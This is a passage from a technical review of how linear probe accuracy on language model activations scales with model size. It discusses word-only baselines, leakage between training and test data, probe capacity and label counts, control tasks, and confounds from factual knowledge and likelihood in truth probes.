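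The floor also depends on the number of labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-only classifier for toxic text has an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so the word-only classifier and the probe need the same number of labels.

When each model writes the texts itself, the floor changes from model to model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a word-only AUROC of 0.88 for sycophantic answers to factual questions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.97 for those from Gemma-3-12B-IT. The activation probes beat the word-only classifiers by 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama and by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma. A comparison of raw scores would favour Gemma, but mainly because its sycophantic answers are easier to recognise from their wording. (Subtracting the floor isn't fair to Gemma either, since it leaves at most 0.03 to gain.)

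Some probes use information beyond the wording of the text. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-8B predict which capabilities a query requires. They are right for 94% of ordinary queries, compared with 86% for the best text-only classifier. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes fall to 60% and that classifier to 39%. The drop shows that the probes also relied on wording, but their lead more than doubled. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier also did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

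### Public safety datasets

Wu and Wei tested 26 public safety datasets before building their own. On 14 of them, they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs and ignores word order. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labels, the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more on 7 of the 14. With the most labels each dataset allows, the probe scored between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14.

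These tests used one model size, so they show how little room there is for a trend across sizes, but they don't show that there is no trend. The datasets also differ a lot. Where the bag of words reaches only 0.70, a probe can still do substantially better. The other 12 datasets had too few usable folds for a word-only score, so they could be better or worse.

### Minimal pairs

The minimal pairs in Wu and Wei's own datasets remove most word cues by construction. In the truth pair about Bruce Darnell's military service, his name and the sentence template occur in both statements, so neither can predict the label. The false answer, here "United States Marine Corps", is always the true answer for someone else, so it also occurs in true statements. Wu and Wei dropped facts in which the subject and the answer share a word, because the shared word would reveal the answer.

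The words can still give away the label when a true statement and its false counterpart are nearly identical. For example, one true statement in Wu and Wei's test set is "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", and its false counterpart has "Angelo" instead. A classifier that sees one statement at a time reaches an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling on the statements about given names, and 0.61 on another relation, "is a subclass of". Wu and Wei report these results and left both relations in the test set.

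Harmful requests are harder to pair with harmless ones, because the harmless version can't be looked up in a table of facts. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote both versions of about 520,000 requests. A program counted the words that kept appearing in only one version. Once a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, the program listed it for use in the other version of later pairs. Large imbalances still built up. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. The word "own" had the opposite imbalance, with a difference of 14,815 pairs. A round of edits reduced these differences to 7,377 and 5,988.

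A single word of this kind has little effect. With an imbalance of 7,377 among 522,671 pairs, a classifier that uses only "never" gets an AUROC of 0.507. But many small imbalances can add up, and the filters may have introduced some. They reject a pair if the harmless request contains an evasive phrase such as "quietly" or "undetected", but not if the harmful one does. The median pair also differs in seven words, which allows more cues than one swapped name would. A word-only classifier trained on the whole dataset is therefore a better check than a list of individual words.

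Even a perfectly balanced set of pairs can contain a cue that no word-only floor detects. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the true statement gives the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* as Hindi, and the false one gives it as Korean. Someone who has never heard of the work but recognises Hindi words would choose correctly, because Hindi is the more plausible answer. The cue is the match between the title and the language. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word can't represent that match, and the word "Hindi" alone doesn't reveal the label because it can also appear in false statements about other works. Larger models probably recognise more languages from a few words, so this cue could make the size trend steeper. A false answer such as Marathi, another Indian language, would weaken the cue.

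### Keeping related examples together

Probes can also score well by memorizing examples. If a dataset contains several examples about the same word, person or topic, a random split puts some in the training set and some in the test set, and a probe can reuse what it memorized about that subject in training.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues found this problem while preparing *Character Information in Language Models*. With about 100 different words and a random split, which let the same word appear in both training and test data, a probe for a word's most frequent letter had an accuracy of 1.000 on Qwen3-8B. When they kept all examples of a word on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.358, compared with 0.309 for always guessing the most common letter. The second result was also misleading, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With a pool of 6,000 words and the same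 grouping, accuracy was 0.845, compared with 0.256 for guessing. The three runs also differed in the number of examples and the layers tested, so the drop from 1.000 doesn't measure exactly how much the repeated words raised accuracy.

A grouped split keeps related examples on one side. The right group depends on the claim.

| What stays on one side | What a probe can no longer reuse |
|---|---|
| All examples about one word or entity | A label it stored for that word or entity |
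| All examples with one sentence template | Wording that goes with a label in that template |
| All examples on one topic or relation | Answers that tend to be right within that topic |

Leaks between training and test data matter for size trends because larger models have longer activation vectors, which can make individual examples easier for a probe to tell apart. Wu and Wei split their truth data strictly, by relation. They split their harm data only by pair, and Claude often wrote several pairs from one original request, so closely related examples can end up in both the training and test sets. The fitted exponent for the CC++ probe on Qwen2.5 is 0.412 for general harm and 0.216 for truth. Some of that difference may come from the easier split, so the two exponents alone don't show that harm becomes readable faster than truth as models grow.

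A leak can also lower a score. Bao and colleagues tested their probes on negated statements about the same facts as the training statements. A probe that had stored "Beijing" and "China" as a true combination would wrongly label "Beijing is not in China" as true. Repeated facts therefore can't explain the success of the probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but they might contribute to the failures on Llama-2-7B. Testing on negations of new facts would show whether they do.

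### Letters stored with a word and letters the prompt asks for

Using these controls, Acharya and colleagues tested whether larger models hold more information about spelling. They probed 16 models from seven families, with 0.6B to 14B parameters, on eleven tasks about the characters in English words, such as identifying the last letter, finding the most frequent letter or counting how many times a letter occurs.

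Their main idea was to apply the same kind of probe in two places. The first was the word "cat" in the neutral sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence'. This sentence doesn't pose a question about letters, so the activations at "cat" show what the model stores with the word. The second was the final token of the prompt 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', where the model is about to answer. A high score at this answer position could come from stored information or from something the question triggered. To isolate the effect of the question, they subtracted the score at the end of the neutral sentence from the score at the answer position.

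They compared both places with a word-only floor, which is the best accuracy among several predictors that use only the word's length, its set of letters without their order, and the letter in the question if there is one. They excluded predictors that determine the answer outright, such as length when the task is to give the length.

The word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters above the floor in all 16 models. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings. The information didn't increase reliably with model size. Its correlation with log parameter count was −0.16 for the first letter, −0.05 for the most frequent letter and 0.47 for the last letter (p = 0.066). The last-letter result is inconclusive, and a modest increase could go undetected with 16 models.

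The effect of the question did grow. In prompts without worked examples, a tenfold increase in parameters changed it by these amounts:

| Task | All layers | First quarter of the layers | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +0.126 | −0.014 | +0.162 |
| Most frequent letter | +0.192 | −0.003 | +0.202 |
| Letter at a given position | +0.140 | −0.011 | +0.138 |
| Letter before a given letter | +0.094 | +0.004 | +0.091 |

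The increases measured across all layers and in the second half of the layers are all statistically significant, while none of the changes in the first quarter is. One flaw in the design is that the answer position comes directly after the word, whereas the neutral sentence ends several tokens after it. But this difference in distance is the same in every model, so it can't produce a size trend by itself.

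The result of the comparison therefore depends on which token position a researcher probes. For the last letter, Qwen3-0.6B scores 0.257 above the floor at the answer position and 0.307 at the word's own token. Phi-4, a 14B model, scores higher at the answer position (0.434) than at the word (0.344). A researcher who probed only the answer position would conclude that larger models contain more information about spelling. The results from Acharya and colleagues show only that more of this information becomes linearly readable when the model is given a spelling question. The models might compute something new, combine information from several tokens, or convert existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

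Several conclusions would have been different without the controls.

| Result without the control | Control | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the last-letter signal at the final token remains when the prompt doesn't ask for it (0.503) | Word-only floor in place of the most common answer | None remains (−0.009) |
| Probes predict how often a letter occurs better than guessing | Word-only floor | Only 2 of 16 models beat the floor |
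| A question before the word makes its last letter more readable, by 0.062 on average | A different opening without a question before the word | The opening alone adds 0.041, and the rest isn't statistically significant |
| The gap between probe and model answers on the last letter closes with size | A scale that doesn't compress scores near 1 | No significant trend |

Acharya and colleagues had to correct the counting task twice. They had drawn similar numbers of examples for each count, but a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so length predicted the answer. After they matched the lengths, the floor was still 0.61. The count could still be guessed from the letter in the question, because about half the words with three occurrences involved "e", and from the number of repeated letters in the word. They then used only words with exactly two repeated letters and balanced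 the letters in the questions, which lowered the floor to 0.40. In prompts with three worked examples, 14 of the 16 models now beat it. The probes did detect some information about counts, which the first version of the task had hidden, but the effect of the question on this task did not grow significantly with model size.

The measurement of stored information may still have one leak, because the split separates words but not tokens. The last token of a test word can also end a training word, so a probe could memorize that token's last letter. Models of every size encode token identity well. If the probes relied on it, the flat trend for the last letter would partly reflect token identity and be weaker evidence about spelling. Splitting the data by token would test this.

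## Probe size and the number of training labels

A probe has more weights on a larger model. A linear probe on one activation has 896 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8,192 on Qwen2.5-72B. The CC++ probe, which reads every layer, has 21,504 weights on the smaller model and 655,360 on the larger one. A researcher who trains the same kind of probe on both models therefore changes the probe's capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, as well as the representation. The effect of the extra weights depends on the number of training labels.

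### What extra dimensions let a probe fit

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the derivation. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to give each point one of two labels. A flat boundary through the origin can separate this many of them perfectly:

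C(p, N) = 2 · Σ (p−1 choose i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, N−1

The formula comes from adding one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) labellings double, and C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

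For example, a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of a square's four corners. Letting the line miss the origin counts as one extra dimension, so N is 3 and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The other two labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

If 4,000 points are labelled at random, a linear probe in 8,192 dimensions can fit every possible labelling, because there are more dimensions than points. In 896 dimensions, the share of labellings it can fit equals the chance of getting at most 895 heads in 3,999 coin tosses, which is less than 1 in 10^280. The share rises abruptly between these sizes, from practically zero at the 1,536 dimensions of the 1.5B model to 94% at the 2,048 dimensions of the 3B model. It is exactly half when there are two points per dimension.

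Real activations make memorising harder than this. They vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a boundary that relies on tiny variation in the others needs very large weights, which the usual weight penalty discourages. Still, a training accuracy of 100% on the 72B model with 4,000 labels would not be evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Why a perfect fit may not help on new examples

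If the labels are random, no probe can beat guessing on new examples, however many weights it has. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that a probe able to fit random labels would make the measurement meaningless. Their warning is right for training accuracy but too strong for accuracy on new examples.

With real labels, Cover's argument can be used to work out how often the training data leaves the classification of a new point undetermined. For 4,000 points in 8,192 dimensions, C(p, N−1) equals C(p, N), so for any new point in general position, some boundary that fits all the training labels passes through it. Some probes that fit the training labels perfectly would therefore classify the new statement as true and others as false, and the result depends on the training method. In 896 dimensions, if the labels are separable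 at all, only about 29% of new points are ambiguous in this way.

Extra dimensions can therefore lower the test score. Suppose true and false statements differ along a single direction, where their averages are δ = 2 standard deviations apart, and every other number in the activation is independent noise with the same standard deviation. A researcher uses the line between the two averages as the probe. With d dimensions and n labels, half of each kind, its expected score is approximately

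AUROC = Φ( δ² / √(2 · (δ² + 4d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4d/n is the error in estimating the two averages, which grows with every added dimension.

| Labels | 896 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The concept is equally clear in both models, but with 1,000 labels the larger one scores much worse. In this example, the probe's extra weights would hide a real gain with size, and the distortion would disappear as the number of labels grew. If the added dimensions also carried information about truth, they could raise the score instead.

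Both effects appear in *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on about 8,300 examples to detect whether a text expresses ambition. At the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe with 80 weights was right 74% of the time, and one with all 896 was right 69% of the time. At the last layer, going from 80 weights to 896 raised accuracy from 85% to 89%.

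### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They used ELMo, an early language model, and a probe that assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. No language model could have learned these random tags, so the probe can do well only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

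| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so nearly all its extra capacity went into memorising. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Using fewer training sentences and applying weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at some settings. Dropout, the most common remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

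Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe on both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

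This dependence on the representation is a problem for selectivity itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, and on a copy with random parameters. Control accuracy was higher on the trained model, so it doesn't measure only the probe. A linear probe scored 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 69.6% and 45.7%.

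Li and colleagues also tested prompting, which needs no separate probe. They trained a prefix of artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods because it reached 74.5% on the control task, so by this test it was the most prone to learning the task by itself. On the random model, however, it appeared the least prone. It scored only 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with a hidden layer reached 47.9%.

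The same problem could distort a comparison of model sizes. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.60 on the control task with a small model, and 0.94 and 0.75 with a large one. Selectivity falls from 0.30 to 0.19, but the concept may still have become more readable, while the readability of word identity increased by more. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only their difference. If control accuracy doesn't rise with model size, a greater ability to memorise words is unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy on the real task.

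Control tasks are also harder to design for truth or harm. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels of whole texts and found that accuracy on the original test set dropped to about 50%. This is a useful check for leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity, since a probe of any size would drop to 50%. A closer equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's task would give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities.

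### Measuring the length of a code

Another approach is to measure both how much data a probe needs and how well it performs once trained. As Belinkov explains, Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 measuring how long a message must be to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In Wu and Wei's description, the sender trains a probe on the labels sent so far and uses it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability q takes −log2(q) bits, so a label given probability 1/2 takes one bit and a confident correct prediction takes almost none.

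Take a small and a large model whose probes end up equally good:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, small model | Bits per label, large model |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Next 900 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Next 9,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3,610 bits | 3,250 bits |

The final scores are the same, but the large model's code is 10% shorter because its probe improves earlier. A probe that gets its accuracy by memorising improves late and so has a longer code. The result still depends on the size of the dataset. With only 1,000 labels, the large model's code would be 40% shorter (550 bits against 910). Confident mistakes also lengthen the code but don't affect AUROC as long as the ranking is right, so a badly calibrated probe can have a long code and a good AUROC.

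Belinkov also recounts an argument against keeping probes simple, which is that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a model has about a property. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure the amount of information, but the claims about model size concern how easily an outside tool can read that information.

### A law for the number of labels

Instead of code lengths, Wu and Wei fitted the learning curve itself. With few labels a probe is close to guessing, at an error of 0.5. With more labels its error falls towards the floor E(N), which the size law gives as 0.147 · N^(−0.216) for truth and the CC++ probe. Their label law is

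E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where D is the number of labels, N is the number of parameters in billions and B is a constant, 3,427 for truth on Qwen2.5. The last fraction is the part of the distance from guessing to the floor that the probe has yet to cover. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so larger models get halfway with fewer labels. According to the law, one label on the 72B model does as much to close this distance as about 12 labels on the 0.5B model.

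With 1,000 labels, D√N is 700 for the 0.5B model (0.49 billion parameters) and about 8,530 for the 72B model. The small model's probe still has 83% of the error that more labels could remove, and the large model's has 29%. The law therefore predicts errors of 0.444 and 0.185, a difference of 0.26. With a million labels, the difference is less than half as large.

| Labels | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Difference | Exponent from these two sizes |
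|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.498 | 0.467 | 0.030 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.412 | 0.081 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.185 | 0.259 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.279 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.127 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.173 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.22 |

A researcher with 32 labels would conclude that model size hardly matters, while one with 1,000 would report a large effect, much of which is a difference in how quickly the probes learn. The exponent also depends on the number of labels. It peaks in the middle of the table, where the 72B model's probe is near its floor and the 0.5B model's is not. Results from a single label budget therefore can't represent the trend.

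The law's predictions differ from Wu and Wei's 70 measurements on Qwen2.5 by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at worst. Using a separate halfway point for each model instead of B/√N reduces the average error to 0.017 and raises the difference at 1,000 labels to 0.32, so the table probably understates how much the trend depends on the label budget.

The square root is less well established than the general shape. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N in the label term vary, they got 0.51 for truth on Qwen2.5 but only 0.16 on Gemma-4 and 0.11 on Ministral-3. In those two families, larger models get barely closer to their floor than smaller ones do with the same number of labels. The constant B also depends on the task. On Qwen2.5 it is 112 for general harm, about a thirtieth of the value for truth, so 1,000 labels falls late on the harm curve and early on the truth curve. This alone could make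 the two size trends look different at that number of labels.

### Does capacity explain the trend?

If larger models scored better only because their probes had more weights, adding weights to the probe on any model should lower the error. Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a neural network that has one small hidden layer and reads the same activation. With a million labels and hidden layers of 16, 64 and 256 units, AUROC fell by an average of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001 across 13 base models. Even the 16-unit network has more than 14,000 weights on Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 8,192 for the linear probe on the 72B model. This is good evidence that, when labels are plentiful, the number of probe weights doesn't explain why larger models score better on truth. The test doesn't cover small training sets, which are easier for a probe to memorise.

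They also tried probes made of two linear maps in a row, which changed almost nothing. This is a weak test for a probe with a single output, because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to a single linear map, so the larger probe can't represent anything new.

The number of layers doesn't explain the trend either. In the three pairs of models with equal layer counts, the CC++ probe's error on the bigger model averages 0.70 times its error on the smaller one across the six tasks, which is the ratio the size laws predict. The bigger model in each pair does have activation vectors with more dimensions, so width remains a possible cause.

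Qwen2.5 14B and 32B both have activations of 5,120 numbers, so a last-token probe has the same number of weights on each. Wu and Wei fitted an exponent to every pair of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, and the lowest for this probe on truth was 0.14. The error must therefore be at least 10% lower on the 32B model, even though the probe has no extra weights. But the number of labels needed to get halfway is almost the same, at 65 for 14B and 63 for 32B. From 7B to 14B, where the activations get longer, it falls from 99 to 65. One pair is not enough to conclude that width determines how fast a probe learns, but it is a reason not to attribute everything to parameter count.

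Across all 20 models, width predicts the CC++ probe's error about as well as the number of parameters does. Wu and Wei predicted each model's error from the other 19 models and measured the typical difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual errors.

| Predictor | Six tasks | Truth only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.216 | 0.187 |
| Activation width | 0.219 | 0.156 |
| Number of probe weights | 0.225 | 0.171 |
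| Number of layers | 0.295 | 0.251 |

A miss of 0.216 means the prediction is typically off by about 24%. Only the number of layers is a clearly worse predictor than the rest. Developers usually increase width and parameter count together, so we can't tell from these models which of the two matters. Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different widths could help separate the two.

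When Wu and Wei replaced model size with width in the label law, the number of labels needed to get halfway fell almost in inverse proportion to width. Added width therefore doesn't do the harm it does in the example with noise. The extra dimensions must either carry usable information or come with a clearer representation. Either way, probes on larger models do better with few labels despite having more weights to train.

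### Probe types with different slopes

The CC++ probe has far more weights than the last-token probe, and its advantage depends on the model. On the truth task with a million labels, its AUROC is 0.08 higher on the 0.5B model but less than 0.005 higher on the 32B and 72B models. Between 0.5B and 72B, error therefore falls by about 0.20 with the last-token probe and about 0.12 with the CC++ probe, and the fitted exponents are 0.279 and 0.216 respectively. The CC++ probe has the smaller exponent in 22 of the 30 combinations of six tasks and five model families.

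Smaller models may spread information about truth over several tokens and layers, while larger ones may hold most of it in a single activation. If so, the last-token probe's results change with model size because of both how much the model represents and how well it gathers this in one place. But the CC++ probe also uses a different training objective, so we can't attribute its advantage on the small model to the extra tokens and layers alone.

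The order is different with few labels. At 32 labels, the last-token probe is ahead at every model size, by as much as 0.28 on the 72B model. At 10,000 labels, the CC++ probe is ahead on the three largest models but not on the four smaller ones, so its error falls more steeply with size. At a million labels, the last-token probe has the steeper trend. Two research groups using different probes could therefore disagree about how strong the trend is, and which group found the steeper trend could depend on how many labels they used.

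### Making probes comparable across sizes

The penalty on large weights, called regularisation, needs tuning separately for each model because a fixed penalty has different effects at different widths. Suppose every number in the activation carries the same signal. A probe with d weights then needs each weight to be proportional to 1/d. The usual penalty measures the sum of squared weights, which is also proportional to 1/d. For the same output, the penalty on an 8,192-weight probe is about a ninth of that on an 896-weight one. A fixed setting would therefore restrain the small model's probe more and could exaggerate the gain with model size. Wu and Wei chose among eight penalties, from 0.0001 to 1,000, for each run of the last-token probe. The penalty should be chosen on held-out data, and a chosen value at the edge of the range suggests that the range is too narrow.

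Researchers can also give all probes the same number of weights by projecting the activations to a common width. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most and keeps each example's position along the first few of them. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 directions for two of its probe types. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried 20, 40 and 80 directions on three models. At the last layer, their probes for ambition had these accuracies:

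| Model | 20 directions | 40 directions | 80 directions | Full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 75% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 82% | 86% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

With 20 directions the smallest model scores best, and with 40 or more the largest does. The differences are small and the models come from different families, but the example shows that equal width doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that represent the concept. In the plots by Marks and Tegmark, truth was prominent among the main directions of Llama-2-70B but not of Llama-2-7B. Keeping only those directions could remove truth from the small model's representations but not the large one's, which would create an apparent trend with model size.

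Random selection avoids this bias. Alain and Bengio suggested training on a fixed random subset of features when a layer has too many. For Qwen2.5, a researcher could train probes on several random draws of 896 of the 72B model's 8,192 features, which would match the width of the 0.5B model. If the large model still scored higher, extra probe weights couldn't be the reason. Otherwise, the result would be ambiguous, because random selection also discards information.

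None of this removes the dependence on the number of labels. Addressing that requires training probes at several label counts on every model, as Wu and Wei did. Even with only 10,000 labels available, training on 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 would show whether the difference between two models is still changing. By the label law, the CC++ probe with 10,000 labels has covered 96% of the distance to its floor on the 72B model but only 67% on the 0.5B model. Comparing the two at the same stage, such as 90%, would take about 74,000 labels on the small model and about 2,200 on the large one, based on their measured halfway points.

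## Facts the model knows and test items it has seen

A probe trained on a million labels still can't determine whether "Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army" is true if the model never learned where Darnell served. The same model may represent truth clearly for the facts it knows. Larger models know more facts, so a truth probe's error can fall with model size even if truth is equally readable in every model.

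### When the fact is missing

Suppose that, for both a small and a large model, a probe correctly labels statements about facts the model knows and guesses on the rest. If the small model knows 60% of the facts in the test and the large one knows 90%, the probe's accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80 on the small model and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 on the large one. The error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, although the models differ only in how many of the facts they know.

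AUROC can exaggerate this further. If the probe gives random but confident scores to statements about unknown facts, AUROC equals accuracy. But if it scores them between the known true and the known false statements, it can misrank a pair only when both statements are about unknown facts, and it then does so half the time. The AUROC is then 1 − 0.4²/2 = 0.92 for the small model and 0.995 for the large one, so the probe's error (1 − AUROC) falls by a factor of 16.

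On the truth dataset, Wu and Wei measured errors of 0.18 at 0.5B and 0.056 at 72B. Two models with perfectly readable truth would produce these errors if they knew 64% and 89% of the facts and the probe guessed confidently on the rest, or if they knew 40% and 67% and the probe gave the rest middling scores. Nobody has measured these shares, but they are plausible enough that we can't tell from the size law how much of the gain is knowledge. The dataset also contains many obscure facts, because Wu and Wei sampled subjects from each tenth of the fame ranking to keep well-known ones from dominating.

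Marks and Tegmark used only statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as number comparisons, so missing facts are a less likely explanation for the trend they found. A probe can also fail on facts the model has stored. In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, truth became linearly readable well after the model had stored the facts. A high probe error can therefore mean either that the model lacks the fact or that the fact's truth is hard to read, and the probe score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

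### Keeping only facts the smallest model knows

One control is to test the smallest model first and keep only the facts it gets right. Wu and Wei did this for their sycophancy dataset, because agreeing with a user's false claim is only sycophantic if the model knows the claim is false. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct whether each statement in a truth pair was true, and kept the pair if it answered yes to the true statement and no to the false one. Of the roughly 576,000 pairs in the truth dataset, 71,708 passed. Wu and Wei expect larger models to know these facts too.

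Probe error still falls with model size in all five families on this dataset. If the 0.5B model has really learned the facts that passed, missing knowledge can't explain this trend.

But passing is weak evidence of knowledge. The actual pass rate is 12%, while a judge that tossed a coin for each statement would pass 25% of the pairs, and one that answered yes to 85% of statements regardless of content would pass 13%. Luck may play a smaller part than these rates suggest, because a guessing model often gives the same answer to two nearly identical statements. The number of pairs that the judge gets exactly backwards gives an estimate of how many passes were luck, because a model that is only guessing produces as many backwards pairs as correct ones.

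The filter also favours facts that a model can guess by matching names, such as the link between *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar* and Hindi. In one pair that passed, the options for A. Boovaraghamoorthy's party are the All India Anna Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam and the National Socialist German Workers' Party.

Selecting facts by the small model's answers also introduces a bias. In the example above, suppose the small model guesses true or false with equal probability for every statement about a fact it doesn't know. Out of 100 facts, it passes the 60 it knows and 10 others by luck. The large model knows the same 60 and three quarters of the other 40.

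| Facts tested | Accuracy, small model | Accuracy, large model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| The 70 that passed, if the probe guesses afresh | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| The 70 that passed, if the probe repeats the small model's lucky answers | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

In the second row, the filter removes only two thirds of the false gain. In the third, the probe reads the same internal signal that produced the lucky answers, so the small model appears better than the large one. Asking about each fact in several wordings would reduce both problems, because fewer facts would pass by luck.

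A model's answers can also understate its knowledge. Marks and Tegmark prompted their models with a few worked examples and found the models' answers surprisingly poor compared with their probes' classifications. A filter based on answers would drop facts that a small model represents but fails to report. It would keep the facts whose truth the small model uses most easily, which may also be the easiest for a probe to read.

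The sycophancy result doesn't transfer directly to the truth dataset, because the probe is applied to claims inside ten kinds of conversation, which larger models may handle better. Training probes on the plain statements from the 71,708 pairs would be a cleaner test. Another test is to plot the size trend separately for each tenth of the fame ranking, which doesn't depend on any model's answers. If the trend is mostly due to knowledge, it should be much flatter for the most famous subjects.

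### True sentences are often likely sentences

A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting familiarity, the probability the model assigns to the text. In Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the statement. For Spanish translations, the correlation is 0.95. As models grow and learn more facts, the probabilities they assign should track truth more closely, so a probe for likely text would classify such statements more accurately.

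Marks and Tegmark built a control dataset called "likely" to test this. It has 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token, according to a 13B Llama model. A probe trained to separate the two groups learns about likelihood without seeing any labels for truth. If truth probes were only detecting likely text, this probe should separate true statements from false ones about as well as they do.

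It was accurate on the Spanish translations and did worse than chance only on sets where the more likely statements tend to be false. For example, the 70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false.

Marks and Tegmark's experiments that pushed activations along a direction are weaker evidence against the likelihood explanation. In the 70B model, the mass-mean direction from the "likely" dataset scored 0.68 for changing verdicts from false to true, higher than the 0.58 for the direction from the city statements. For changing verdicts from true to false, it scored only 0.27, compared with 0.89 for the city direction. All these tests used Spanish translations, for which likelihood and truth nearly coincide. Repeating them on negated translations would separate the two better.

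A comparison across sizes needs this control at every size, using each model's own probabilities to classify endings as likely or unlikely. An ending that a 13B model ranks 100th may rank differently in a 7B or 70B model, so a single set of labels would be more accurate for some sizes than others.

The truth dataset from Wu and Wei has no negated statements, so a probe could score well on it by recognising familiar pairings of subject and answer. Their sycophancy dataset partly tests for this. In one of its ten formats, the user says "I don't think the answer is ..." and the assistant agrees, so the sycophantic version contains the correct answer. A probe that only detected unfamiliar pairings would get this format backwards, but its error over all ten formats could still be as low as about 0.10. Reporting the error on this format separately would show whether the trend with model size depends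 on familiarity.

### How memorisation changes with size

In the extreme case, the training data contains the test items themselves or close copies, which researchers call contamination. This can affect truth probes unevenly, because a true sentence such as "Paris is in France" appears in many more documents than its false counterpart.

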